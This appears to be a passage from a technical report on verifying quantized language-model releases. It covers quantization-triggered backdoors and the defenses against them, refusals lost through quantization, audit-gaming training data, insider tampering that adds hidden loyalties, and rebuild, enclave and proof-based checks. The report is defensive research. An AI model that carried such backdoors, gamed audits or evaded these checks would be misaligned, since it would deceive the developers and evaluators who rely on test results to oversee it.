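2. Give those same inputs to the full-precision version of each layer, and measure how its outputs differ from the quantized layer's.
3. Find the main directions in which the outputs differ.
4. Add a correction to each quantized layer that restores the full-precision result along those directions.

For each layer, the calculation is:

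**repaired output = quantized output + (full-precision output − quantized output) × P**

P is a matrix that keeps only the chosen directions. The method assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, so it would preserve a backdoor already active at full precision.

Seo and colleagues tested their method against earlier defenses on four small models. The table compares one of the easier cases, in which the quantized model inserted the name "McDonald's" into its answers, with a different type of attack that Zhan and colleagues published in 2026:

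| Defense | Attack success, inserted content in Qwen2.5-3B | Attack success, Zhan and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 0% | 58.7% |
| QVec | 0% | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard, which adjusts how weights are rounded | 0% | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 0% | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0% | 0.3% |

The earlier defenses worked well against the first attack but barely worked against the second. QVec also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 5 to 11 percentage points, perhaps because Seo and colleagues used the same untuned α for every model.

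ReQOR did much better, but in one group of tests the quantized model still refused 11% of harmless requests after the full correction. That correction also increased the average model's memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, which loses much of the memory saved by quantization. The small correction added only about 0.1 gigabytes. Seo and colleagues didn't test GGUF formats or backdoors designed to evade ReQOR. A new type of attack had just defeated three earlier defenses, so it would be unwise to treat ReQOR as a guarantee.

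A publisher who uses one of these defenses has to add it to the recipe. The recipe must include the seed for random noise, as it must for a DARE merge, and the correction file for ReQOR, because the publisher makes that file by running the model.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that QVec doesn't protect against malicious quantization software. A rebuilder who compiles a clean copy of the software can detect that attack, so rebuilding and QVec cover different risks.

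### How ordinary quantization changes safety

Quantization can also make a model less safe without an attacker. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined whether developers could skip safety tests if a quantized model still wrote good answers. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to seven billion weights in GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ formats.

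Quality scores did not reliably show whether a model still refused harmful requests. In nine combinations, answer quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the original, while the share of harmful requests refused fell by at least ten points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the quality limit. The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points while refusals fell by 68 points.

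| Format | Models tested | Good quality but far fewer refusals | Rejected after safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2, including the near miss | 3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Refusal rates changed by less than three points in the 5-, 6- and 8-bit GGUF files, according to the AI model that judged the answers. A second AI judge relabeled 11,470 answers, and all ten problem cases remained. But no person checked the labels, and the tests used only single messages in English. The results for AWQ and GPTQ come from 11 files, so they don't show that those methods are always worse than GGUF at 4 bits.

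Quantization doesn't always make models less cautious. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which compression sometimes made models more likely to refuse, and moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved their trustworthiness. The effect depends on the model and the method, so a developer has to measure it.

Kadadekar also built a quick screen that looks for changes in the wording of a model's refusals, such as more varied opening phrases. The screen flagged all ten problem cases for full safety testing and classed 23 of the 45 quantized files as low risk. Since Kadadekar designed it using these files, it may miss problems in others.

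### Exact copies that don't work

The broken files that Patodiya rebuilt came from a larger survey of Ollama's official library. Patodiya tested 305 files, made from 35 model versions, on short programming tasks. Seven failed almost completely. On a longer test of 164 tasks, six of them solved none and the seventh solved six. One would answer with a fluent introduction, then write the name and description of a function but no code.

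The five rebuilt files had the right weights for their recipes, so the fault was in the recipes. The 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved none of the 164 tasks without a calibration file, and between 106 and 113 when Patodiya used one. The same recipe without calibration left the smaller 1.5B model working, so nobody could have predicted the failure from the recipe alone.

All seven failures were 2- or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion weights. Ollama was still distributing the five rebuilt files unchanged in October 2026, two months after the survey. A 15-task test, which usually took about 30 seconds per file, flagged all seven. Patodiya then ran a longer test on 66 of the files that had passed, and none failed in the same way. But the tasks covered only Python programming, so a file could pass and still be bad at something else.

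### Why not test the released file?

These results support a serious objection to rebuilding. A developer could instead run the full evaluation on the exact file it plans to release and publish the file's hash with the results. The tests would cover any effects of quantization, including any backdoor it had activated. Users would only have to compare hashes, and nobody would need to identify the compiler the publisher had used.

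For a developer with one or two files to release, evaluating those files directly is the better plan. If Heron's lab runs the model only on its own servers, in a single 8-bit version, it should evaluate that version. The same applies to a GPTQ file that outsiders can't reproduce.

The plan becomes impractical when there are many files. Patodiya's survey covered almost nine files per model version, and it excluded files over 8 gigabytes. Bartowski's repository for Qwen3.5-0.8B alone has 23 quantized formats. Developers might be able to run automated tests on all of these, but some safety evaluations require experts to spend days or weeks looking for dangerous abilities, and few developers could repeat that work 23 times.

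Publishers also have to remake files after the original release, such as when hardware changes or software turns out to be faulty. A TensorRT engine, for instance, may not work on the next generation of GPUs. In 2024, according to Patodiya, llama.cpp's developers found that many existing GGUF files used the wrong rule for splitting text. Publishers had to convert those models again, and any earlier test results applied to the old files.

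Many quantized files also come from outsiders. Heron's lab can't test a file that the volunteer will make next month, and the volunteer probably can't repeat the lab's evaluation.

If an insider adds a secret loyalty to a model during quantization, even a full evaluation of the released file may never trigger it. A developer mainly concerned about tampering therefore has reason to rebuild the file as well as evaluate it.

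A matching rebuild can't replace testing, because the checkpoint's test results don't automatically apply to the quantized file. For 5-bit and larger GGUF files from a trusted developer, Kadadekar's results suggest that refusal behavior usually carries over. For 2- and 3-bit files, and for 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ files, it is safer to assume that it doesn't until someone has tested the file.

### Dividing the work

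Developers and publishers can save effort by using each method for what it does best:

| Check | Which files | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation | The checkpoint, and one file in the most widely used quantized format | Dangerous abilities and other risks that take a long time to assess |
| Short tests | Every derived file | Broken output, lost refusals and behavior that appears after quantization |
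| Rebuild | Every derived file that others can reproduce | Tampering or mistakes after the evaluation |

The short tests should give the same prompts to the checkpoint and the derived file. They need to include harmful requests, to check whether the derived file refuses fewer of them, and ordinary requests, to check for needless refusals or inserted content. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) proposes testing adapters in a similar way, by running the same adapter on the full-precision model and on the quantized model it will be used with. Inspecting the adapter's weights was less useful, because malicious and harmless adapters had similar-looking weights.

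A few hundred prompts can reveal a large change in refusal rate. Suppose the checkpoint refuses 90% of 150 harmful requests and the quantized file refuses 80%. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a 10-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. A 3-point fall could easily be due to chance, and the tester would need more prompts to tell. Any clear fall should lead to a full safety evaluation of the quantized file.

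Short tests of a quantized file aren't enough if nobody has reason to trust the checkpoint's developer. An attacker could build a backdoor that works only when the model has been quantized and the prompt contains a secret phrase, so that a short test finds nothing. If the developer isn't trusted, the full evaluation should cover the quantized file that people will use, though it could still miss the phrase.

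Evaluators should publish the hash of every file they test, so that rebuilders can identify it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. The chapter defines a "model" as including its different versions, such as those with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. The examples don't include quantized versions, but the list is open-ended. When developers assess a model's risks, they generally have to consider all the versions that contribute to them, including those "used widely". A popular quantized version released by the developer seems to qualify.

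The Code's requirements fit the division of work above fairly well. Developers must run lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life, and their reports to the EU's AI Office must describe the versions they release and how the risks differ. The Code doesn't oblige a volunteer who quantizes someone else's model to do any of this unless the volunteer has signed it. Its definition of "reproducibility" covers consistent evaluation results, not rebuilding a file.

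Developers could misapply the Code's provision on "similarly safe or safer" models to quantized versions. A model that qualifies is exempt from some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access after release. One condition is that it scores no higher than a safe reference model on quick benchmarks. Quantized models often meet this condition because they are slightly less capable, even if they refuse fewer harmful requests. The Code also requires that the model have no known differences from the reference model that are likely to materially increase risk, but a developer who hasn't tested refusals may not know of any.

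### From the stored file to the running service

A correct, well-tested file on a company's disk doesn't show that its online service is running that file. A provider could save money by secretly using a smaller model or heavier quantization, and *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to detect this. Secure hardware can sign a record of what ran, but only certain chips support it. A cryptographic proof can show that the provider did the calculation correctly without revealing the weights, but proving every answer takes too much computation. Statistical tests of the answers take little computation but can miss a more heavily quantized copy of the same model. *IMMACULATE* proposes random audits, in which the provider commits to a model in advance and has to prove facts about its answers to a few requests that look like any others. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests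 and each audit has a 1% chance of detecting a false answer, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it. The system slowed the service by about 1%. It assumes that the provider cheats often to save money, so it could miss one that gives a different model to a single targeted user.

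## Who can rebuild, including when weights are secret

Anyone with enough disk space can rebuild a quantized file from a public checkpoint. If the checkpoint is secret, the lab has to give someone access to rebuild the file, or use technology that lets outsiders trust a result they can't reproduce.

### Public rebuilders for open models

Open models already have most of what a public rebuilding service would need. ggufpacker publishes attestations, and Liu and Tsai have released the program they used for their census, so others can rescore the same 198 repositories as publishers change them. But models seem to have no equivalent of reproduce.debian.net, which publishes failures as well as matches.

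A model rebuilder could work in much the same way. For each new file with a manifest, the rebuilder would repeat the quantization and sign a short statement. The statement would give the result, the build environment, and the hashes of the checkpoint, the manifest, the published file and the rebuilt file. The rebuilder would then add the statement to a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry without being detected.

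Such a log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the top hash. To show that a result is in a log of a billion entries, the operator supplies 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, and an operator who had deleted a mismatch couldn't produce that proof. The operator could still show one version of the log to a targeted user and another to everyone else. Independent observers, called witnesses, guard against this by comparing the top hashes they receive. Sigstore already runs a log called Rekor for software signatures, and model rebuilders could probably use it instead of setting up their own.

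A log entry shows what a rebuilder claimed and when, but a dishonest rebuilder can log a false match, so users still have to choose which rebuilders to trust, as Debian users do with repro-threshold. The log also makes it harder to target one person, because if download programs refuse any file whose hash isn't in the log, an attacker can't send somebody a special version of Heron without leaving a public record.

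### The work for a trillion weights

The largest open models have around a trillion weights, which take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. A rough estimate for one computer with a fast disk and a 1-gigabit internet connection looks like this:

| Step | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Download the checkpoint | 2 TB | 4.4 hours |
| Hash it at 1 gigabyte a second | 2 TB | 33 minutes |
| Convert it to a 16-bit GGUF file | 2 TB read, 2 TB written | 67 minutes |
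| Quantize it to about 4.8 bits per weight | 2 TB read, 0.6 TB written | 4.8 hours |
| Hash the result | 0.6 TB | 10 minutes |

The total is about eleven hours, nearly all of it unattended. The quantization time is the least certain figure, because it assumes a computer that takes two minutes for Heron's seven billion weights and proportionally longer for a trillion. A rebuilder can improve the estimate by timing a small model first.

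The rebuilder needs to download the whole published file only to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise, its header and hash are enough. Extra formats don't require another download or conversion, but quantizing the model into 23 formats, as bartowski did for Qwen3.5-0.8B, would take this computer more than four and a half days.

GPTQ would take longer. At the speed that Frantar and colleagues reported, one A100 would need about 23 hours for a trillion weights.

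None of this is expensive. Even if a suitable machine cost $2 an hour, eleven hours would come to $22, plus storage and any download charges. The labor needed to investigate mismatches is likely to cost more.

Volunteers do much of the rebuilding for Debian, and they could do it for small models. A hosting site such as Hugging Face has an advantage with large models because it already stores the checkpoints. But a hosting site shouldn't be the only rebuilder, since an intruder on its servers might be able to change both the file and the reported result. Companies that sell access to open models also have a reason to contribute, because their customers rely on those files. A government institute could pay for rebuilding the few dozen most popular models without much effect on its budget.

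### Committing to a secret checkpoint

A lab that keeps its weights secret can still publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the checkpoint without revealing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that nobody can in practice find a second file that fits it.

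An ordinary SHA-256 hash is binding, and nobody could work backwards from it to seven billion weights. But it isn't completely hiding, because anyone who already has a copy of the file can confirm that it is the right one. A thief could use the published hash to prove to buyers that a stolen checkpoint was genuine. The lab can prevent this by joining a secret random number, *r*, to the file before hashing it:

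**commitment = SHA-256(r ‖ checkpoint)**

The symbol ‖ means that one follows the other. Suppose Heron's lab keeps its weights secret. On the day of the tests, the evaluators calculate the commitment from the file they loaded, sign it together with their results, and add it to a transparency log. Six months later, the lab gives *r* and the checkpoint to an admitted rebuilder. If anyone has changed a single weight since the tests, the rebuilder gets a different value.

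The evaluators have to sign the commitment because a lab could otherwise publish commitments to ten checkpoints and later open whichever one suited it. They also need to test the final checkpoint. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Such tests give early warning of problems, but if the lab continues training afterwards, rebuilding a conversion or quantization cannot link the released model to the checkpoint the evaluators tested.

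A lab should also commit to its checkpoint before the evaluators reveal their questions. Luck and colleagues designed training data that allowed a model to pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and then score less than 30% on new examples of the same kind. The audited and deployed models were the same, as the commitment was meant to ensure, but the developer had seen the audit questions before committing. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of attack.

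A commitment ties the lab to one checkpoint, but it doesn't show how anyone made the quantized file. The four main arrangements for checking that step place trust in different people:

| Arrangement | Who sees the weights | Whom outsiders must trust | What outsiders can check | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second team in the lab | Lab staff | The lab | A signed statement and the published hashes | A few staff and separate machines |
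| Embedded assessors | Lab staff, and assessors if the lab allows it | The assessors, and any lab equipment they use | The assessors' report, with possible redactions | Assessors' time and the lab's help |
| Accredited laboratory | Lab staff and the laboratory | The laboratory and its accreditor | A certificate listing the hashes | Fees, secure premises and delay |
| Secure hardware | Nobody outside the lab | The chip maker and the program's authors | A signed pair of hashes and the program's source code | Engineering work and suitable hardware |

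### A second team inside the lab

The arrangement that needs the fewest resources is the one Tor Browser's developers use, in which one team makes the release file and another repeats the work on separate machines before anyone signs it. This takes about eleven hours of computing for a trillion weights, so a lab could do it for every release.

The second team has to be separate in practice. If it takes the checkpoint from the release team's folder, it will reproduce any change somebody made there. It should get the checkpoint from the evaluators' storage, check it against their commitment, and compile the quantization program itself from reviewed source code. It also needs its own signing key, and the release system should reject a file without both teams' signatures. The heads of the two teams shouldn't report to the same manager, or that manager could order both to sign.

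Banerjee and Aarne recommend supporting measures such as access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and programs for detecting insider threats. They also count misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers. This matters for rebuilding because labs increasingly let AI agents write and run their software. If both teams use the same model to quantize the weights, a fault or hidden loyalty in that model could affect both files in the same way. It is safer to run the second build with a short, fixed script that people have reviewed.

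The lab can test the arrangement with a drill in which an authorized tester alters one superblock in the release team's copy without telling the second team. The release system should then reject the file. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government run broadly similar exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security.

Outsiders can see that the second team signed a hash, but only the lab can confirm that this team exists and did the work. In-house rebuilding protects an honest lab from an intruder or a junior employee, but it does much less to reassure people who distrust the lab's leaders.

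### Embedded outside assessors

An embedded assessor works inside the lab for another organization. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides which information belongs in those categories.

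These terms could allow rebuilding but don't clearly provide for it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing the role of embedded evaluators in September. They are to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Checking how the company turns a tested checkpoint into a released file would fit that description, but Amodei doesn't list it as a task.

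In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, which may or may not allow it to rebuild a file. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could defeat the purpose of a rebuild, because learning of a mismatch is most useful before the release.

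Redactions should be less of a problem for a rebuild than for a broad risk assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Assessors can report a successful rebuild by publishing only two commitments and the word "match", which reveal nothing to a competitor about how the model works. A mismatch is harder to explain in public, since a useful report might mention the model's layers or number formats. The lab and the assessors should therefore agree in advance that the lab can't redact the result itself.

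METR's assessment also gives an idea of the labor involved in embedding assessors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessment included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data, so a rebuild would be a much smaller job. Assessors with access to the checkpoint and a clean machine might repeat a quantization in a day or two.

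SE Gyges argues that METR can't act as a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given it. Staffing matters less for rebuilding, which needs few people. Social ties also matter less, because reporting whether two hashes match leaves little room for generous interpretation, though a dishonest assessor could still lie.

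The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers and METR has only an agreement with the company. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until a law protects that access, the best safeguard may be a lab's public promise to release an assessor's statement with every model. The lab could still dismiss its assessors, but the public would see that its next model had no statement.

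If assessors use the lab's equipment, an insider who controls it could install a quantization program that reproduces the altered file, or a hashing program that reports a false match. Assessors should start from a machine they have wiped, compile their own tools, and compare the checkpoint with the commitment they calculated during the tests. The weights can stay in the building because assessors need to take only the hashes with them.

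### An accredited laboratory

The United States already uses outside laboratories to compile software for voting machines. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, accredits laboratories to test voting systems, and the systems' manufacturers pay for the work. After reviewing the source code, the laboratory makes what the EAC calls a trusted build. The agency's certification manual sets out three stages:

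1. The laboratory wipes a computer, installs the compiler and other tools on it in an isolated environment, and records a hash of the result.
2. It confirms that the source code still has the hashes recorded during the review, and loads the code onto the computer.
3. It compiles the program, records the hashes of the finished files and makes the installation media.

Witnesses from at least two organizations, the laboratory and the manufacturer, take part in every stage. This creates a chain of evidence from the code the laboratory reviewed to the program election officials install.

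For a secret version of Heron, the laboratory would verify the checkpoint against the evaluators' commitment and then make the official quantized release itself. Because it wouldn't have to match someone else's file, this arrangement suits GPTQ and other methods whose results change with the type of GPU. A later rebuild could still provide a second check where the method is repeatable.

Two differences from voting machines would cause trouble. Voting software changes rarely, so a manufacturer can wait for a laboratory, but an AI company may release several models a year and replace their quantized versions whenever its hardware changes. A leaked checkpoint would also be worth far more to a thief than most voting software, and sending 2 terabytes of secret weights to another organization would create another place to steal them from. The laboratory's staff could instead bring their tools to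 the AI company and make the file there, on a computer they had wiped.

No agency seems to accredit laboratories for this work yet, so there are no prices to compare. Fees would have to cover vetted staff, secure premises and perhaps weeks of preparation before the first build. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards agency, NIST, to write voluntary security guidance for AI systems, which could include a procedure for trusted builds. Companies would be paying the laboratories that check them, so an accreditor would have to watch for laboratories that become lenient to keep customers.

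### Quantizing inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to run safety tests on secret models. Their system has an optional preparation step that quantizes the model first:

1. The enclave starts from a known program and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and measurements, which are hashes of the program and the firmware beneath it.
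2. The developer compares the measurements with those of the program it expects and checks the chip maker's signature. It then encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it in.
3. The enclave decrypts the model, quantizes it, and calculates the hashes of the original and quantized versions.
4. The enclave encrypts the quantized model and returns it to the developer. The chip signs the pair of hashes, the enclave publishes them in a transparency log, and then it shuts down.

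An outsider never sees the weights, but knows that the measured program turned the evaluated checkpoint into the released file if the first hash in the log belongs to the checkpoint and the second belongs to the file. The lab can make this link with plain hashes, or change the program to calculate commitments that include *r*.

This statement is an incomplete manifest. The enclave signs the two hashes and the measurement of its program, so outsiders know the recipe only if the program contains it. If the developer supplies a calibration file with the model, the enclave should sign the hash of that file too. Otherwise somebody could change the file without leaving a trace in the log.

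The measurement is also only a hash, so to know what program it represents, an outsider has to rebuild the program from its source code and get the same measurement. Schnabl and colleagues publish their build scripts so that people can do this. With secure hardware, outsiders therefore rebuild a public program instead of the secret model, and the methods of Debian and Bitcoin Core already work for such a program.

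Unlike a lab that wants to verify a release, Schnabl and colleagues use the preparation step to quantize the model so that it fits in the enclave for testing. They suggest that the developer can then deploy the full version, treating the test of the quantized one as a valid approximation. Kadadekar's results on refusals make that approximation doubtful for some formats. Evidence that one file was made from the other is still useful, whether the developer releases the quantized model or the full one.

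The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with llama.cpp on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. Its published costs are for answering 500 questions in each of three tests:

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of cores without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| L40S GPU without an enclave, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 |

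The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processor cores, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives this second factor as 21.7, but that figure matches the cost of ordinary cores without an enclave, relative to the GPU.

These figures are a poor guide to how long quantization would take in an enclave. A developer quantizes a file once, whereas a test may require thousands of answers, and llama.cpp quantizes on ordinary processor cores. Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Builds* (2025) is a better comparison because it compiles ordinary software in similar enclaves. The enclave took 42 seconds to start, and builds took 14% longer. If quantization slowed by a similar percentage, the 4.8 hours for a trillion weights would become about five and a half.

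Memory would probably be a bigger obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues' enclaves had no permanent storage and could need memory several times the size of the program they loaded. Two terabytes of weights wouldn't fit in most machines' memory, so the program would have to load a few tensors at a time, quantize them, and update both hashes as it went. llama.cpp's methods allow this because they treat each block separately. GPTQ needs a GPU with secure features, and when Schnabl and colleagues wrote, those features didn't work across multiple GPUs.

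Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, which holds the keys behind the signatures. In the prototype, this was Amazon, which also owned the computers. Researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections on other makers' chips, including with one attack that gives the processor false information about where its memory is and another that sends it malicious interrupts. The signed measurements let a verifier stop accepting firmware once someone finds a flaw in it, but attestations made before the discovery remain doubtful.

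Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on hardware from several makers. This is a strong check on a repeatable quantization, since an attacker would have to break every maker's enclave to produce matching false statements. Using several makers also gives a thief more chances, because breaking any one enclave would expose the weights. A lab more worried about theft than tampering might prefer a single maker.

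### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. It lets a lab prove a statement about a model it has committed to while revealing nothing else about the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each reply. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that also proves that a language model ran correctly.

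FlashProve already works for large models, but it is slow. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5-megabyte commitment. Proving a reply then takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Anyone can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds.

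Proving that somebody quantized a model correctly is a different problem, and no published system seems to do it for a large language model. Running a model is mostly matrix multiplication, for which cryptographers have found unusually efficient proofs, but llama.cpp's scale search is largely rounding and comparing, which are much harder to prove. For a trillion weights in Q4_K, the search involves 21 trillion trial roundings. The proof would also have to reproduce the exact rounding of the processor's arithmetic.

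A lab could prove something simpler, such as that every stored code is the nearest one to the original weight at the chosen scale, which needs one check per weight and no search. But a dishonest publisher could choose the scales freely, so the proof would be weaker than an exact rebuild. For now, proofs of quantization aren't a practical substitute for the four arrangements.

Proofs could still help with the last step, checking that the online service uses the rebuilt file. After rebuilding a file, an embedded assessor could calculate a FlashProve commitment from the same weights, if the system supported the weights' number format. Users could then check occasional replies against an externally confirmed commitment. Anthropic hasn't promised that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all agree, so an assessor would also need to review the code.

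### An insider who controls the release

Suppose one person controls the release pipeline for Heron's secret version and wants to add a hidden loyalty during quantization. Without a rebuild, that person has to alter only one file. Each arrangement adds something else to corrupt:

| Arrangement | What else the insider has to do | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Second team | Alter that team's tools or copy of the model, or have a manager order it to sign | The second team, or evaluators who kept the commitment |
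| Embedded assessors | Tamper with the equipment they use, or persuade the company to limit their access | The assessors, or the public if a promised statement doesn't appear |
| Accredited laboratory | Corrupt the witnesses, or replace the file after the build | The laboratory, or anyone who compares the deployed file's hash |
| Secure hardware | Get people to accept a malicious program's measurement, or break the chip's protection | Anyone who rebuilds the program, or a verifier using another maker's chip |

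For an open model, the insider would have to control enough public rebuilders to satisfy the user's rule, and any honest rebuilder could still report a mismatch.

All four arrangements fail if the insider can change the record of which checkpoint the evaluators tested. The rebuild would then start from the wrong weights and still match the released model. The evaluators should therefore calculate the commitment themselves, on the machine that runs the tests, and publish it before the release team receives the checkpoint.

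The insider could also alter the approved file after the rebuild, when the pipeline copies it to the company's servers. Anthropic has described a confidential computing design in which the weights stay encrypted until a key server verifies that the environment requesting them can be trusted. The company says it is exploring versions in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. If an outside key server released the key only for a file whose rebuild had matched, the insider couldn't put an altered file into service without help from that server's operator. A fault at the key server could delay a release, but the lab could reduce that risk by requiring approval from any two of three servers.

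A senior executive is harder to stop than an engineer, because an executive may be able to overrule the second team, end the assessors' access, or order staff to bypass the secure hardware in an emergency. The strongest protection would be a law requiring a certificate from an accredited laboratory, since the executive would have no authority over the laboratory. No such law exists, so the most practical choice for an AI lab today is probably to have a second team rebuild every release while embedded assessors check the commitment, watch the build and publish the result. The executive would then have to silence people who work for someone else, and the public could see that a result was missing.
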